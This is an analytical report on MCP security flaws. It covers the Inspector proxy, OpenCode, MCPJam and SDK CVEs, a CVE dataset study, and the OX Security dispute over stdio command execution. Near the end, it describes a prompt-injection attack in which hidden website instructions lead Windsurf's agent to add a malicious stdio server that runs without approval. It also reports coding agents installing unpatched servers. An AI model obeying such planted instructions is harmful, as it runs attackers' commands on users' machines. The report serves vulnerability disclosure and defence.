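The closest match to the Inspector flaw is in OpenCode, an open-source AI coding agent. Before version 1.0.216, OpenCode automatically started an HTTP server that ran shell commands without authentication, according to *CVE-2026-22812 Detail* (2026) in NIST's vulnerability database, the NVD. Any program on the machine could use the server, and so could any website, because its CORS setting was too permissive. The Inspector's proxy had both weaknesses. The main difference is that developers start the Inspector to test a server, whereas OpenCode's server started automatically, so people who had never tested an MCP server could be exposed without knowing it. Whoever found the flaw emailed OpenCode's support address on 17 November 2025 and got no response, according to OSV's *GHSA-vxw4-wv6m-9hhh* (2026). The CVE entry followed in January 2026.

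MCPJam Inspector, a separate tool for developing MCP servers, had almost the same flaw. Versions up to 1.4.2 ran commands contained in HTTP requests without checking who had sent them. GitHub classified both flaws as missing authentication.

The MCPJam advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-232v-j27c-5pp6* (2026) reproduces, rates MCPJam's flaw as more severe than Anthropic's. Its stated reason is that MCPJam listened on every network interface, so an attacker could send the request directly, while the earlier attack needed a victim to click a malicious link. But Anthropic's proxy was open to the same direct attack before its fix, so the two flaws are more alike than the advisory suggests.

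MCP's official TypeScript software development kit (SDK) had a related but narrower flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* explains that the SDK's protection against DNS rebinding was off by default before version 1.24.0. Servers built with it therefore didn't, by default, check the Host header, which can reveal DNS rebinding. An attacker could use only the tools and data that a particular server offered, and only if that server ran over HTTP on localhost without authentication. GitHub scored the flaw at 7.6, compared with 9.4 for the Inspector flaw.

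The SDK entry dates from December 2025, almost six months after the Inspector fix, so the MCP project secured its testing tool well before it secured the library that other developers build on. According to GitLab, servers created with one helper function now get the check by default on localhost, but developers with custom setups have to add it themselves.

A second OpenCode flaw, from October 2026, also let an attacker run commands, but it was of a different kind. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenCode opens a web address supplied by a remote MCP server when a user signs in to that server. On Windows, the vulnerable versions passed this address to PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line shell, in a way that let part of it run as a command. The missing check was on the content of the address rather than, as in the Inspector, on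 the sender of a request.

The October flaw has more in common with the Inspector's second flaw, from September 2025, in which a malicious server also sent a crafted web address. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* explains that MCP clients are prone to this because they have to launch a browser for the user to sign in. Careless handling of the address at that step can lead to command execution.

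### How common such flaws are

A few examples show that the mistake was not a one-off, but not how often developers make it. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) tried to study MCP flaws systematically by searching the CVE catalogue for entries from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". The search returned 119 records, but most concerned something else with the same initials, such as Linux kernel drivers. Removing these, along with duplicates, passing mentions and incomplete entries, left 24 flaws.

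| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Text from an attacker becomes part of a command | 7 |
| Path traversal | A file path leads outside the permitted folder | 5 |
| Remote code execution | An attacker gets code to run in some other way | 4 |
| DNS rebinding | A website reaches a local service under its own name | 2 |
| Unauthorized access | The program acts without the permission it should require | 2 |
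| Other types | Various, with one flaw of each type | 4 |

Command injection and remote code execution make up 11 of the 24 flaws, or 46%. Unauthorized access, the label closest to missing authentication, accounts for two, or 8%. The researchers attributed four flaws (17%) to inadequate access control and 18 (75%) to insufficient checking of input. Most of the flaws therefore differ from the Inspector's. In a typical case, a program takes a file path or an argument from a request and uses it without checking. Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, the version-control tool, passed arguments to Git commands this way.

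The dataset probably undercounts flaws caused by missing authentication. It lists the MCPJam flaw as a failure to check input and records no access-control problem, although GitHub classifies the flaw as missing authentication. GitHub's label fits better, because a tool for starting MCP servers has to accept commands and should check who is sending them.

Important flaws are also missing from the dataset. The researchers claim to have kept every known high-severity case, but their list omits CVE-2025-49596, the Inspector flaw, which they discuss elsewhere in the paper. It also omits OpenCode's January flaw. That flaw's CVE description doesn't mention MCP, so a search for the term would not find it.

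Even a complete list of reported flaws would not give a rate without the number of tools that researchers examined. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports a much larger count, 253 flaws in 118 MCP servers. That averages about two flaws per affected server, but it does not give the share of all MCP servers that have a flaw.

Part of the growth in reported MCP flaws must also come from more people looking for them. A single investigation by the security firm OX Security led to more than 30 reports to developers and at least ten CVE entries, according to the firm's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. But some flaws are never counted. Poireault reports that Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, patched the October flaw without publishing an advisory or requesting a CVE number. Researchers who look for serious flaws in MCP software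 find them, but the available counts are too uneven to support a stronger claim.

### Weak defaults, fast growth and old techniques

Lumelsky writes that the Inspector flaw exposed "a new class of browser-based attacks against AI developer tools". These attacks used old techniques against new targets. Cross-site request forgery and DNS rebinding are much older than MCP, and the same post describes the browser flaw that the attack relies on as 19 years old. He and colleagues found that none of the six MCP flaws they studied in detail needed a novel technique. This is encouraging in one respect, because the defences are also well known. Jupyter Notebook, for example, already used session tokens when the Inspector had none.

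Several of these tools had weak defaults. OpenCode started an open server automatically, MCPJam listened on every network interface, and the TypeScript SDK came with its protection switched off. A more recent example is Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes how Langflow's automatic login, on by default, gave a session with full administrator rights to anyone who requested one. An earlier fix had made the tokens expire sooner but still let strangers get them.

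He and colleagues trace the weak defaults to the MCP specification, which at first left many security requirements open. A revision from July 2026 requires OAuth 2.1, a standard way of granting access, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). In the same article, the internet security company Akamai warns that the revision also creates new risks and leaves more of the work to developers.

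However, the specification doesn't explain the Inspector flaw well. The request that made the proxy start a command was part of the Inspector's own design, so stricter rules for MCP messages would not necessarily have covered it. In the SDK's case, according to NVD's entry, MCP's security guidance already recommended against running local HTTP servers without authentication, but the SDK's defaults did little to protect developers who did so.

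The role of fast growth is harder to establish. He and colleagues show that the number of MCP projects on GitHub rose rapidly from early 2025 to early 2026. More projects would produce more flaws even if each developer were as careful as before, so the rise does not show that haste made the software worse. The dataset is too imprecise to test this, because 20 of its 24 entries give only the year of disclosure. A better test would compare MCP with other ways of connecting models to tools, which the researchers suggest as future work.

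Older, slower-growing software has had similar trouble. *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) gives the example of a 2024 flaw in Git that let a malicious repository run code on the machine of a developer who copied it. Another example is Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through more than 795 npm packages in 2025. It used a standard npm feature that runs a command when someone installs a package. Neither Git nor npm is an AI tool, and both had been widely used for more than a decade.

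Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports a problem specific to AI: coding agents install outdated MCP servers that they know from their training data, and nobody is patching the serious flaws in those servers. An abandoned package normally loses users as developers move to its replacements, but an agent that keeps choosing it can bring in new users.

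### Whether starting a local command is itself a flaw

In April 2026, OX Security argued that MCP's stdio transport is itself a critical vulnerability, a deeper problem than missing authentication. Anthropic's SDKs take a command from an application's settings and pass it to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If the command does something else, the SDK reports an error only after running it. Tenable's test with `sleep` had produced a similar result in the Inspector.

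This is dangerous only when the command comes from someone other than the application's developer. OX Security found several products that let other people supply the command. Langflow let anyone who could reach its settings page add a stdio server, and the researchers found more than 915 copies of Langflow on the public internet. They also ran commands on six companies' live platforms.

OX estimates that the design affects software with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download figure is a poor measure of the danger, because an application built with an SDK is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command.

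OX wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs to make every application built on them safer. It proposed letting users choose only from a list of commands the developer had approved. It also proposed a setting, `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`, that developers would have to turn on before an application could run arbitrary commands.

Anthropic declined and, according to OX, called the behavior "expected". A longer version of the reply appears in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX and promotes its author's own security tool. In that version, Anthropic calls running a command an explicit part of stdio and says the design "does represent a secure default". LangChain and FastMCP, two projects that build on MCP, gave similar answers. According to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, they all argue that a universal standard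 should be flexible and not restrict what developers can run.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives part of the reasoning. A local server runs with roughly the same privileges as the application that starts it, so a malicious server can run code once the user launches it. The policy warns that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not isolate the server from the rest of the machine. This is a sound answer to the complaint that a local server can harm its user, but it does not address OX's main complaint that a stranger may get to choose the command.

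Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, accepts that OX found real flaws in individual products but rejects its description of the cause. Many developer tools read a command from a settings file and run it. Jupyter has done so since about 2015, and Git runs scripts called hooks after certain operations. By OX's reasoning, all these tools would be vulnerable. Hirschberg argues that hooks are a normal feature of Git, and that the 2024 Git flaw was that a stranger's repository could install one.

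That distinction fits the Inspector well. Before version 0.14.1, it ran any command for anyone who could reach the proxy. Later versions still run any command, but only for someone with the session token. Anthropic fixed the flaw without changing stdio. The setting OX proposed would not have helped, because the Inspector has to run whatever its user types and so would have needed to turn that setting on.

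Hirschberg's comparison is less convincing as a defence of the current design. The Shai-Hulud attackers exploited this kind of feature even though everyone regarded it as normal, and some package managers have since restricted it. The Inspector flaw also supports OX's position, because the maintainers of the official testing tool failed to keep strangers' commands away from stdio, and it is optimistic to expect every other developer to succeed.

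Flowise, another tool for building AI agents, is OX's best example of how difficult it is to restrict commands safely. Its developers had allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX's researchers bypassed these restrictions in one step with an option of `npx`, a permitted program that runs other programs. The example also weakens OX's own proposal for a list of approved commands. Many common MCP servers start through `npx` or a similar program, so the list would have to restrict arguments as well.

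The attack on the Inspector sends a command straight to the proxy, without involving a model. Flaws like this differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads to trick it into misusing its tools. Making models better at resisting manipulation would therefore not prevent the attack on the Inspector.

An attacker can also use prompt injection to reach stdio. OX demonstrated this with Windsurf, an AI-based code editor. The victim copies an innocent-looking prompt from a malicious website, and the site supplies hidden instructions when Windsurf visits it. Windsurf's agent adds a new stdio server to the MCP settings file, and the editor runs the attacker's command without asking for approval. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the victim has to copy the prompt.

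Hirschberg considers this the new part of the problem. Developers of older tools assumed that a person would review a settings file before a program acted on it, and an agent that can edit the file removes that safeguard. Hirschberg prefers the approach of direnv, a tool that loads settings for each project folder. It asks the user to approve the exact contents of a file and asks again after any change. A similar rule in Windsurf would have made the editor ask the user before running the attacker's command.
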